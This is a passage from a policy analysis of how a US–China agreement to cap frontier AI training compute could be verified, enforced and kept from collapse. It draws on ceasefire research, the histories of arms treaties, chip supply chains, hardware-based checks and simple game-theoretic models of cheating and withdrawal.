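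The observers in these cases rarely had to detect a breach. But either power could secretly break a limit on AI training, so monitors of an AI agreement would have to find a breach before they could judge it.

### Declared strength and shared control

*Information, Agreement Design, and the Durability of Civil War Settlements* (Mattes and Savun, 2010) argues that the sides in a civil war may stay unsure of each other's military strength after the fighting stops, and that this uncertainty can break the peace. The paper studied 51 agreements. According to Kane's summary of the results, a return to war was less likely where third parties monitored the terms, particularly where each side reported its own forces and the third party had the right to check. The monitors did not have to promise to fight.

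In the AI equivalent, each power would declare its large data centres and the number of chips in each, and outsiders would check the declarations. Even an incomplete declaration would be useful, because if inspectors later found a large undeclared site, the government could hardly call it a misunderstanding. Kane suggests that mediators should doubt a party that resists disclosure, and the same test would apply to a government that promised to limit training but refused to count its chips.

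The political scientists Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie proposed power-sharing as a different substitute for an enforcer. In a 2003 study of 38 civil-war settlements, they argued that former enemies can protect themselves by dividing up the power of the state so that neither can turn all of it on the other. They found that peace lasted longer when a settlement combined more kinds of power-sharing (political, territorial, military and economic). When they analyzed the four kinds separately in 2005, only the territorial and military kinds had an effect of their own.

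Mozambique is an example. The government accepted most of the political demands of the rebel movement RENAMO by January 1992, yet the two sides did not sign until October. Walter shows that they spent much of that time negotiating how each would be protected. They agreed on a national army with 15,000 soldiers from each side, and RENAMO kept control of the regions it already held. The United Nations sent about 6,000 peacekeepers. After the 1994 election the president refused to bring RENAMO into a coalition, as the rebels had feared, but they did not go back to war. They still had their soldiers and still ran the five provinces they had won.

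The United States and China already have their own territory and armies, which RENAMO had to bargain for, but they share no control over the AI they would be limiting.

### Retaliation instead of a guarantor

Walter argues that a guarantor must have its own reason to uphold the agreement, enough force to punish whichever side breaks it, and a visible way to show that it means to act. Many states would have a reason to uphold an AI agreement between the United States and China, but none has enough force to punish them. The United Nations Security Council cannot provide that force either, because both countries hold a veto.

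Two rivals can try to enforce an agreement themselves by punishing each other's violations. According to Fortna, this can keep a ceasefire only if peace is worth more in the long run than a successful attack, each side can detect a violation in time to respond, and accidents do not set off a cycle of reprisals. Whether cheating on an AI agreement would be worthwhile depends on how large a lead it could win. Detecting violations in time is a problem in any case. The most capable models take months to train, so a government that discovers a forbidden training run in its second week can start its own and lose little time, but one that finds out only when the rival releases the model is already months behind.

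Retaliation in kind also destroys the agreement. If China broke a training limit and the United States responded by breaking it too, the punishment would be fair, but no limit would remain. Smaller penalties would be better, and each country has some. In April 2025, Washington restricted sales of an Nvidia chip to China, and Beijing restricted exports of rare earth metals. But they did this during a dispute over tariffs and technology, so if either government used the same tools to punish a breach of an AI agreement, the other could easily dismiss it as another round of the trade war.

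Retaliation is the most readily available substitute for an outside enforcer, since neither country needs anyone's permission. The channel for AI incidents that the two governments announced in September could help with accidents and false alarms, but neither government can use it to detect a hidden training run or punish a company in a third country.

### The countries that make the chips

A few other countries could put pressure on both powers, because advanced chips depend on very few companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each controlled good used in nuclear programmes has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the chips themselves.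 In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could refuse to supply whichever power broke an agreement.

In practice, this threat is lopsided. Dutch export rules have kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, so the threat of losing them could deter China only if the agreement first supplied them, which the United States has worked hard to prevent. The threat is barely credible against the United States, because Taiwan depends on American weapons for its defence and ASML's machines contain American parts. These countries would fail Walter's test, because they could not punish both sides equally.

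Belfield's version of the idea is aimed at countries other than the two rivals. Under his proposed Secure Chips Agreement, only countries whose rules for frontier AI met an international standard could import the best chips. That could be a powerful incentive for a country with no chip industry to comply. He would begin with a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identity number, so that sellers' records could show where the chips went. The records could not show what anyone computed on them, and chips already delivered would keep working after the supply stopped. He expects building such institutions may take years or decades. He also assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and concedes that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if better methods or training spread over many small sites changed that.

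### An international inspectorate

Belfield also proposes an international AI agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. It would start by testing frontier models and agreeing on safeguards, then monitor whether countries kept to them, and finally try out audits and inspections of data centres. It could detect a forbidden training run at a site it was allowed to visit, but not at one it did not know about, and its only means of punishment would be to report what it found.

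The nuclear model puts the weakest checks on the United States and China, the two powers an AI agreement would most need to bind. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which superpower pressure did much to enforce, requires inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, but the five recognised nuclear powers, including these two, choose which of their civilian sites to open. When the IAEA finds a serious breach, it reports to the Security Council, where both countries have a veto.

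Belfield hoped the agency would grow out of the network of government institutes that test AI models. When he wrote in September 2024, the network had members from ten countries and the European Union but not from China. The United States has since rejected global governance of AI, so an agency with authority over American laboratories looks further off than it did then. The outside auditors under the White House Accord could be a first step toward such an agency, since an international body might one day check their work, but the accord gives Chinese officials no access to their reports.

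### Checks built into the chips

Inspectors might need less access if the chips could supply the evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes fitting each AI chip with a small extra processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm, for example, that the chip had taken no part in a training run above the agreed limit. Some versions could also block forbidden jobs. No other proposed substitute for inspectors' access combines detection with a kind of enforcement.

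A device like this is only useful if both rivals trust it. Aarne and Petrie expect that security features in existing commercial chips would fall short, because manufacturers build them for lower stakes and in a hurry. They also recall suspicions that the US National Security Agency planted weaknesses in two American encryption standards. One of their proposals is for each bloc to make its own version of the extra processor and for everything to pass through both. The chip would lock if the two outputs differed, so neither country would have to trust the other's processor. This comes close to the power-sharing that Hartzell and Hoddie recommend, as neither side could change the rules alone. Both sides would still need to trust the case protecting the part that compares the outputs, and the second processor would add to the cost, perhaps raising it from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

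Both sides would also have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest cameras, a resident observer from each major bloc, and thorough tests on about one in every thousand finished devices. At that rate, if a cheat slipped in 1,000 doctored devices, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was tested. With 100 doctored devices the chance falls to about 10%, and with a single device to 0.1%. A secret training run needs thousands of chips, but one compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system. Sampling is a much better defence against large-scale cheating than against model theft, which would have to be stopped at other points.

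Another gap is that a government could stockpile existing ordinary chips, or build new ones without the extra processor, and train AI in an undeclared data centre. Aarne and Petrie would rely on a registry of chip factories, chips and data centres to catch this, and on national intelligence agencies to search for whatever the registry missed. They assume that states would retaliate against any cheating they discovered, so the scheme still depends on mutual punishment.

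In April 2025 all this was a proposal. Aarne and Petrie thought that a basic version could expand fairly quickly, but that early devices would probably be improvised for particular chips and would not satisfy a suspicious rival for long. Belfield describes a simpler check, which Shavit proposed in 2023. An auditor sends cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips, and a chip busy with an undeclared training run cannot solve them in time. The auditor learns whether the chip is free but not what work it is doing, which protects commercial secrets. However, a chip may be busy for innocent reasons, and the method works only on chips the auditor already knows about. Neither government announced anything of either kind after the three summits of 2026.

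### Witnesses from other countries

None of these substitutes turns a large group of states into an enforcer. Walter warns that states sharing the job through a multilateral body are less convincing guarantors, because the parties can see any hesitation among the members. But monitoring an agreement takes much less than enforcing it. Fortna found that unarmed monitors did almost as well as armed ones, and that adding more of them made no difference, so a modest-sized body could be worth having if both sides believed it.

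Organizations with large memberships have supplied monitors even when great powers objected. In 1956 Britain and France attacked Egypt alongside Israel and vetoed Security Council action. The General Assembly, where every country has a vote and none has a veto, sent the first armed UN peacekeeping force to the Sinai. The force stayed for more than ten years, but it depended on Egypt's consent. Egypt told it to leave in May 1967, and war broke out within three weeks.

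The United States and China could also invite neutral monitors without letting anyone else join their agreement. The Korean armistice did this, but it let each side nominate monitors. One side chose Sweden and Switzerland, the other chose Poland and Czechoslovakia, and the inspectors soon divided along the same lines. An agreement with more members would offer more candidates, and neither power could as easily fill the monitoring posts with friendly countries.

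Witnesses would have less influence over these two powers than over most of the governments in Fortna's data. She argues that publicity deters a government more when it depends on others for aid, weapons or diplomatic support, and the United States and China depend on others less than almost any other country. Publicity could still hurt them, since American companies need Taiwanese factories and Chinese companies need foreign customers. A finding by respected inspectors would also make it harder for a violator to blame its rival.

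Some of the evidence can come only from countries that have accepted obligations of their own. Swedish engineers could inspect a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia if the American or Chinese government invited them, but neither government could give them access to one in Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates. If those countries stayed outside the agreement, the registry could no longer track chips that entered them.

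## How long have two-power and many-party arms treaties lasted?

Arms treaties are a closer precedent for an AI agreement than ceasefires, because rival governments use them to limit dangerous technology while staying armed and independent. Washington and Moscow made three famous ones with no other party, and all three have ended. Most of the famous treaties with many members are still in force. The table gives eight examples, with the years from the day each took effect until it ended, or until December 2026 if it is still in force. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* (2025), a catalogue for the US Congress, covers all but the naval treaty.

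| Treaty | Parties | In force | Years | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | 1972–2002 | 30 | The United States withdrew to build missile defences |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty | United States, Soviet Union (later Russia) | 1988–2019 | 31 | The United States withdrew after accusing Russia of a breach |
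| New START | United States, Russia | 2011–2026 | 15 | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the term ran out |
| Washington Naval Treaty | United States, Britain, Japan, France, Italy | 1923–1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice, which ended it for all five |
| Open Skies Treaty | 34, now 32 | Since 2002 | 24 | The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) | 191 | Since 1970 | 56 | North Korea left in 2003, and three nuclear-armed states never joined |
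| Biological Weapons Convention | About 190 | Since 1975 | 51 | Nobody has left, but the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 193 | Since 1997 | 29 | Nobody has left, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

The three two-power treaties lasted 25 years on average, while the four surviving many-party treaties have already lasted about 41. Much of that gap comes from what lawyers count as the end of a treaty. The comparison also mixes treaties that have ended with treaties still in force. The chemical convention, for example, is younger than the INF Treaty was when it ended.

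### What ended the two-power treaties

The ABM Treaty limited defences against long-range missiles. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other would have to build many more to be sure of getting some through, so both were better off without the defences. The United States gave notice in December 2001 and left six months later. President George W. Bush's administration argued that the danger now came from states such as North Korea, Iran and Iraq, which the treaty did not bind. It also mattered that Republicans in Congress had long wanted a national missile defence and that Russia was too weak to punish the United States for leaving. Moscow responded by abandoning START II, a treaty on long-range weapons that had never taken effect.

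The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 Washington accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and American officials dated the first tests to 2008. If they were right, both sides complied with the treaty for about 20 years, although it stayed in force for 31. China had never joined and had built a large force of missiles in the banned range. Trump complained in 2018 that "China is not included in the agreement", and the United States withdrew the following year. Russia's breach was reason enough to leave, so nobody can tell whether the treaty would have survived if it had bound China as well.

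New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It ran for ten years and allowed one five-year extension, which the two governments used in 2021, so it could not have lasted longer than it did. In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped taking part in inspections and data exchanges but promised to respect the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over*, by the arms control analysts Lewis and Stein (2026), mentions a reported handshake deal not to do anything drastic for six months.

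Disputes about countries outside the treaty helped prevent a replacement. Moscow offered to keep the main limits for the time being, but Washington wanted a better deal that included China, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). Moscow wants a new deal to take account of NATO's combined arsenal, which includes British and French weapons, according to RT en Español's *El mundo lleva meses en un vacío nuclear* (2026). China has little reason to accept a cap. It has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). The three presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'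 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

Outsiders therefore played some part in ending all three treaties, but a wider treaty might not have done better. China turned down an invitation to join arms control talks during Trump's first term because it had far fewer weapons than the United States and Russia. If Washington and Moscow had insisted on China's signature from the start, they might have had no treaties.

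Countries outside the two-power nuclear treaties were also slow to undermine them. China tested its first bomb in 1964, and about half a century passed before an American president cited its missiles as a reason to leave a treaty. A new AI developer could undermine a training limit much sooner.

### How the many-party treaties have fared

The Washington Naval Treaty had five members, but as in a two-power treaty, notice from any one member would end it for all. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3, with smaller shares for France and Italy. Japan resented its lower share and gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty lapsed two years later. The United States, Britain and France tried to go on without Japan by signing a new treaty in 1936. It let them build bigger ships and guns if outsiders did, and by 1938 they were using that clause.

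The Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory, has continued without its two most powerful members. The United States accused Russia of violations and left in November 2020, and Russia followed about a year later. The other 32 countries can still fly over one another, but most of them wanted to watch Russia. The treaty has been in force for 24 years but served its main purpose for only about 20.

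The NPT looks much stronger. Only North Korea has left, and it went on to build nuclear weapons. That is one exit in roughly 9,000 years of membership, added up across all members. But most members had neither the means nor the wish to build a bomb, and pressure from the superpowers brought in some of the others. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out and built nuclear weapons.

Iran may be the next to leave the NPT. Iranian lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). By November several drafts were ready and awaiting a decision from the leadership, a member of parliament said in RIA Novosti's *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026). The treaty would remain in force for everyone else, but an Iranian exit could lead to others,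 because the Saudi crown prince has said his country would match an Iranian bomb.

No state has left the biological or the chemical weapons convention, but members have broken both. The Soviet Union signed the biological convention in 1972 and then expanded a secret weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, yet Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992. Syria joined the chemical convention in 2013 and kept using chemical weapons in its civil war. Even so, the chemical convention has achieved much of what its members wanted, since they had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by 2023.

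The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the United States rejected a verification plan in 2001. A government that wants to cheat has little reason to leave such a treaty, because it can have the weapons and still keep the reputation of a member. The fact that no member has left may therefore mean that members are complying, or that cheating is so easy that nobody needs to leave.

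### How often states leave treaties

Exits from treaties are uncommon but routine. In *Exiting Treaties*, Helfer (2005) counted 1,547 withdrawals from many-party treaties of all kinds between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. Only 191 of the 5,416 many-party treaties concluded after 1945 had lost a member, so a few agreements must account for many of the exits. In most five-year periods, exits equaled 0.5% to 1.3% of all ratifications up to that point, or about 0.1% to 0.3% a year.

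Helfer also found that older treaties were more likely to have lost a member. Of those concluded between 1945 and 1949, 14% had lost at least one by the end of 2004. He suggests that treaties may have an average shelf life, but a simpler explanation is that members of older treaties have had more time to leave.

He left two-party treaties out of the count, partly because their records were less reliable and partly because an exit from one has a different effect. The United Nations has recorded many more exits from two-party treaties than from many-party ones, but states have also signed many more of them, so the totals don't show which kind states leave at a higher rate.

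Studies that look only at arms agreements are few and small. *The Institutional Design of Arms Control* (Budlong, 2021), a master's thesis, examined 29 agreements and found that lasting more than 24 years was associated with having at least one nuclear-armed member and, more surprisingly, with having no verification. Seventeen of the 29 agreements had no verification.

That doesn't mean negotiators should leave out inspections. Two of the unverified agreements are voluntary groups of countries that export nuclear goods and had cooperated for more than 45 years. Most of the verified ones were between Washington and Moscow, which had the most reason to distrust each other. Several of the agreements that Budlong classed as short were simply less than 24 years old.

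Budlong did not compare two-party agreements with larger ones. She reports that Andrew Reddie did and found no significant difference in how well members complied, but this does not show whether either kind lasts longer.

### What one exit does

*Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) explains that a two-party treaty ends when one party leaves, while a many-party treaty normally continues among the rest. This rule alone can make many-party treaties look much more durable.

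Suppose each party to a treaty independently has a 2% chance of leaving in any given year. A two-party treaty survives the year only if both stay, which has a chance of 0.98 × 0.98, or about 96%. The chance that it lasts 30 years is 0.98^60, or about 30%.

If each member has a 2% chance of leaving each year, a treaty with a hundred parties would almost certainly still be in force after 30 years. Each member would have a 55% chance (0.98^30) of still belonging, so the treaty would have lost about 45 of them. But a historian who measured how long treaties went without losing a member would probably call the same treaty short-lived, even though its members behaved no differently, because there is an 87% chance that at least one of the hundred leaves in the first year.

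Suppose that two of the hundred members are *indispensable parties*, meaning that the treaty cannot achieve its purpose if either leaves. The United States and China would be indispensable to a limit on frontier AI, since it would achieve little without both of them, however many others stayed. The chance that both remain for 30 years is again 0.98^60, or about 30%. The other 98 members keep the treaty legally in force, but on these assumptions they don't make it any more likely to achieve its purpose.

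Each additional essential party lowers the chance that all of them stay. If a limit on AI also depended on three other states, because of their chip factories or data centres, the chance that all five stayed would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. Leaving those three out would not help, because they could do the same damage from outside the agreement.

Some treaties require particular states to join. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and can take effect only when 44 named states have ratified it. By May 2025, 178 states had ratified it, including only 35 of the 44, so it is still not in force. Helfer notes that if it did take effect and one of the 44 later withdrew, the whole treaty would presumably end. Other treaties end when membership falls below a minimum, such as six parties for a 1952 convention on women's political rights.

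### Whether more members make leaving harder

The example assumes that the United States and China would be equally likely to leave either kind of agreement. An inclusive one would last longer if its size made them more reluctant to leave, and there is some evidence that leaving a treaty harms the country that leaves.

In *Damaged Relations*, Schmidt studied 222 cases between 1945 and 2010 in which a state was the first to quit a many-party treaty while the others stayed. Schmidt matched the remaining members with similar states that had never joined the treaty, then compared how many of the quitter's other existing treaties each group ratified before and after the exit. In the seven years after the exit, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer of these treaties than expected from the comparison states, which hardly changed their behaviour. Both groups could see the exit, so the likely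 cause is the quitter's damaged relationship with its former partners rather than a general reputation for unreliability.

A state that quits a typical treaty with about 25 members would have 339 ratifications over seven years instead of 368. If the loss per member were the same in a treaty of any size, a state would lose about 115 ratifications by quitting a treaty with a hundred parties and about one by quitting a treaty with two. The last figure is an extrapolation, because Schmidt did not study two-party treaties.

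A larger membership should therefore increase the damage a state suffers by leaving, but that damage is small. A government that expected a decisive lead in AI would hardly give it up to keep 115 ratifications, many of them of minor treaties. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so Schmidt looked closely at one of them, France's 1966 departure from NATO's status of forces agreement. The other members had known it was coming but were still angry and tried to punish France. The statistics also show that the damage from quitting a security or economic treaty can spread to other subjects.

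Schmidt counted only the first exit from each treaty because one departure makes others more likely. That weakens the example's assumption that members decide independently. Russia left Open Skies soon after the United States did, and the imaginary hundred-party treaty could easily lose more than 45 members if they followed one another out.

### What eight treaties can support

The assumed 2% is close to the actual exit rate for Washington and Moscow. The United States left the ABM and INF treaties, and Russia's suspension of New START is close enough to an exit to count as a third. By then, the two governments' years of membership in these treaties added up to about 146. Three exits in that time is a rate of about 2% a year, roughly ten times the rate in Helfer's data for treaties of every kind.

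But with only three exits, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4% to 6% a year. A two-party treaty would have a 79% chance of lasting 30 years at the lower rate and a 2% chance at the higher one. Even that range assumes that the rate never changes and that one pair of governments is representative of all others, and China was not a party to any of the three treaties.

The choice of treaties also affects the averages. Washington and Moscow have smaller agreements that have lasted longer than the famous ones, including a 1988 agreement to notify each other of missile launches. After Russia suspended New START, both said they would keep notifying each other. Adding such agreements to the table would raise the two-power average, while adding the test-ban treaty, which still has not taken effect after 30 years, would lower the many-party average.

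The eight treaties cannot show which kind lasts longer. Each of the three two-power treaties ended or went unrenewed partly because of countries that had not joined. The Washington Naval Treaty and the main purpose of Open Skies did not survive the loss of an essential party, even though both treaties had other members.

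## What would make the United States or China leave an AI agreement between them?

Washington and Moscow left their arms treaties at a rate of about 2% a year, but that average does not explain why they stayed for decades and then left. Their reasons matter for both a two-power AI agreement and a multilateral one, because either would need the United States and China.

A government can break an agreement secretly, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention, or give notice and leave, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty. Secret cheating is harder to guard against, and game theorists have a simple condition for when a government gains from it.

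### When cheating pays

Let v be the yearly value of the agreement to a government, and w the yearly value of a race without one. A government that cheats makes a one-off gain, g, such as the lead it wins from a secret training run. If its rival finds out within a year and both then race permanently, the cheater gains g but loses v − w in every later year.

Those later years count for less, because governments care more about the present and because the agreement might have ended anyway. D combines the two. It is the weight a government puts on next year compared with this one, multiplied by the chance that the agreement survives until then. Next year's loss counts as D(v − w), the loss in the year after as D²(v − w), and so on. Adding up the whole series gives the condition for keeping the promise:

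g ≤ D(v − w) / (1 − D)

In an invented example, the agreement is worth 10 a year to a government and a race is worth 4. If the government gives next year 90% as much weight as this year and is sure the agreement will survive, D is 0.9 and the limit is 0.9 × (10 − 4) / (1 − 0.9) = 54. The government will comply unless it would gain more than 54 by cheating.

If there is also a 20% chance each year that an outsider wrecks the agreement, for example by releasing a model that makes its restrictions pointless, D falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the limit falls to about 15. The two governments trust each other as much as before, and no outsider has acted yet. But the agreement now has only an 11% chance of lasting ten years, so each side has much less to lose by breaking it. A gain of 30 from cheating would not have tempted either government before, but now it would.

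This seems to contradict Nilsson's finding that excluded rebels' fighting had almost no effect on the signatories. But her signatories had foreseen that fighting, and they may never have signed deals that it would have made not worth keeping. An AI developer that nobody foresaw could lower D after the signing.

The condition covers only cheating. A government will leave openly if it decides that w is greater than v, even when D is close to 1. In AI, both values are guesses about a technology that changes every few months. A president who fears a catastrophe will put a low value on a race, and one who expects to win will put a high value on it. When Trump said in September that he was reluctant to do anything because America was leading, he was in effect giving a high estimate of w.

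### How far ahead the United States is

Published estimates of the American lead look incompatible. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, in April and estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier (CAISI, 2026). But Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap had "closed almost completely". According to Business Today (2026), the Stanford report put Anthropic's top model only 2.7% ahead in March, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at around 3% in October.

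A gap of a few per cent can amount to a lag of many months. The best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a seven-month lag is about eight points. One of the strongest models at the end of 2025 scored about 152, and eight points is roughly 5% of that. The other percentages come from different scales and shouldn't be converted into months this way, but they are compatible with a substantial lead. The sources disagree about whether China has ever been ahead. Stanford found that the two countries had traded first place several times since early 2025, while no Chinese model has ever led Epoch AI's index.

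The strongest evidence that America's AI lead is vanishing came in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 for text on Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a lead of six to 12 months might have disappeared. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American testing institutes, found the model significantly below the latest frontier models in cyber tests. Those tests matter more than users' preferences for an agreement on dangerous abilities, so the United States probably still leads by some months in the abilities such an agreement would cover.

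### What a cheater could win

Suppose both countries accept a cap on training compute and one secretly keeps scaling up. The other would still improve, because *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that better data and algorithms continue to help under a cap. If extra compute accounts for half of normal progress (an invented share), the cheater's lead would grow each year by about seven points on Epoch AI's index, equal to six months of normal progress.

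A year of secret cheating by the United States would therefore extend its lead over China from seven months to 13, while a year of secret cheating by China would bring it almost level. The United States has more to gain from cheating if the largest benefits go only to a country far ahead, but China has more to gain if governments mainly fear being behind.

Slow detection makes cheating more attractive to both countries. A cheater that goes unnoticed for two years instead of one collects its gain twice and loses the benefits of the agreement a year later. With D at 0.9, the yearly gain above which cheating is worthwhile then drops from 54 to about 26.

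Aarne and Petrie, who proposed building checks into AI chips, also modelled how an agreement's design affects the temptation to cheat. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1 and the value of either losing the race or suffering a catastrophe at 0. In one example, they valued winning at 1.5 and assumed a 10% chance that a race ends in catastrophe. Cheating is then worth 1.5 × 0.9 × the cheater's chance of winning, which is less than the value of cooperating if that chance is below 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

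One analysis concludes that the most stable agreement is the one that gives the first defector the least advantage. It therefore prefers a design in which chips only report what they have done and each side relies on the threat of retaliation. The alternative is for every chip to refuse forbidden work, under rules that no country can change alone. If one country secretly learned to unlock its chips under that design, its rival's would stay locked until the rival learned to do the same, and the cheater's lead would grow in the meantime. When chips only report, the rival can resume training as soon as it detects a breach.

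Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the reporting design to be more stable. But both sides would keep large amounts of unrestricted compute, so a very fast race could follow if the agreement collapsed. They would prefer locks if breaking the rules for a few hours could bring decisive power, but in 2025 they did not find that plausible.

The model probably makes agreements look somewhat more stable than they are, because it treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe for everyone. Aarne and Petrie admit this is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the 74% threshold would fall to about 68%.

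The leading country is hard to recruit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a country with an 80% chance of winning might still join, given plausible values. But with the values in their own example, staying out would be worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to that country, slightly more than the 1 it would get from cooperating. It would have to put the risk of catastrophe at about 17% or higher for joining to be worthwhile. Otherwise its rival would have to make concessions to bring it in, and it might want to leave if those concessions stopped.

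### How much notice to require

None of the treaties Finke surveyed sets conditions under which the parties could declare its purpose achieved and end it. Most let a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" threaten its highest interests. Finke would keep such a clause in an AI agreement and require four months' notice.

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China accept a cap on training compute, and that a country outside the agreement then acquires enough chips to train at the cap and starts building a data centre. The signatories want to be free to move ahead again before the data centre is ready. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke chose a four-month notice period for withdrawal. This is short but not unusual, since 28% of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study required less notice.

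The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons requires twelve months' notice of withdrawal, and a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is fighting a war. With twelve months' notice in Finke's scenario, the outsider could open its data centre after four months and use it for another eight while the signatories still had to obey the cap. A government that foresaw this might cheat instead of giving notice. Even with a four-month notice period, the signatories would have to detect the building work and give notice on the day it began to be free of the cap when the data centre opened.

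Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider could build frontier AI. The clause is therefore much more necessary for an agreement between the United States and China alone than for one that includes every capable state. Even without the clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state withdraw after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, and Finke thinks an outsider catching up would probably be such a change.

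Longer notice also has advantages. A power that leaves because it expects to win gains less if its rival has a year to prepare, and diplomats have more time to change its mind. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1993, began talks with Washington, and suspended the decision in June, a day before the three-month notice period ended. It left for good ten years later.

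Finke also recommends that the agreement end after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap, and if the parties could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Governments may sign more readily if the cap is not permanent. But the reason to comply weakens as a fixed end approaches. With the invented values above and D at 0.9, a five-year agreement that both sides expect to end on time could withstand a gain from cheating of at most 19 in its first year, not 54, and none in its last. If both expect cheating in the final year, they also have less reason to comply in the fourth. Finke sees part of this problem, noting that developers confident the agreement would not be renewed could spend its last months preparing to scale up. To avoid the problem, the parties would have to settle the renewal well before the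 fifth year.

### When the leaders change

Trump's assurance to Xi in Shenzhen covered only the time they are both in charge. Trump's term ends in January 2029, while Xi may stay longer, because China abolished its two-term limit on the presidency in 2018. An agreement that rests on their relationship would therefore be vulnerable when Trump leaves office.

If each new presidential term had an even chance of bringing an American withdrawal, and there were no other risk, the same invented values imply that the agreement could withstand a gain from cheating of about 25 in the first year of a term but only about 14 in the last. The agreement would therefore be at risk before an election as well as after it, because Beijing would have less reason to honour an agreement that might end within months.

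The United States and China have already lost one AI channel through a change of US administration. In May 2024, officials met in Geneva for the first intergovernmental dialogue on AI. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 Asia Society briefing, the Geneva channel did not survive the change of administration, while the Lima understanding remained. Neither was a binding agreement, but a dialogue needs officials to keep attending, while a joint statement can stand for years without further action.

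The United States might be less likely to leave an AI agreement if the Senate had approved it as a treaty. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko compared several thousand US agreements and reported in 2019 that treaties lasted longer than executive agreements, which do not need the Senate's two-thirds vote. The legal form itself may not be the cause, though. A president who can win 67 votes has support in both parties, so the next president is less likely to object, and presidents may choose treaties for commitments that were already secure.

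Senate approval did not stop President Bush from leaving the ABM Treaty or President Trump from leaving the INF Treaty, and neither asked the Senate before withdrawing. The main advantage of a treaty would be that Senate approval shows Beijing how much support the agreement has in the United States. China could not offer the same kind of evidence, because its legislature follows the party leadership.

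Finding 67 Senate votes for an AI treaty with China would be hard, and an executive agreement would be much quicker. Republicans also lost ground in November's midterm elections, so Trump will face a less friendly Congress for the rest of his term.

### Agencies that cannot deliver

Even a president who wants to keep the agreement needs officials who can carry it out. Asia Society argues that neither country has a body with both power and expertise in frontier models. CAISI knows more about testing these models than any other part of the American government, but it cannot stop a release, and companies let it test their models voluntarily. In April the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked at Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations.

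China's foreign ministry conducts international talks but cannot give orders to the military, the planning commission or the cyberspace regulator. The Chinese counterpart to CAISI is a network of research institutes, some of which test models, but the network itself has no authority.

Accidental breaches are more likely if Chinese ministries don't report their projects to one another. Suppose inspectors find that a Chinese military laboratory has trained a model above the cap. The foreign ministry might not have known about it, and Washington could not easily tell whether Xi had ordered it. If Washington assumed he had and retaliated, the agreement could end even though neither leader had chosen to leave.

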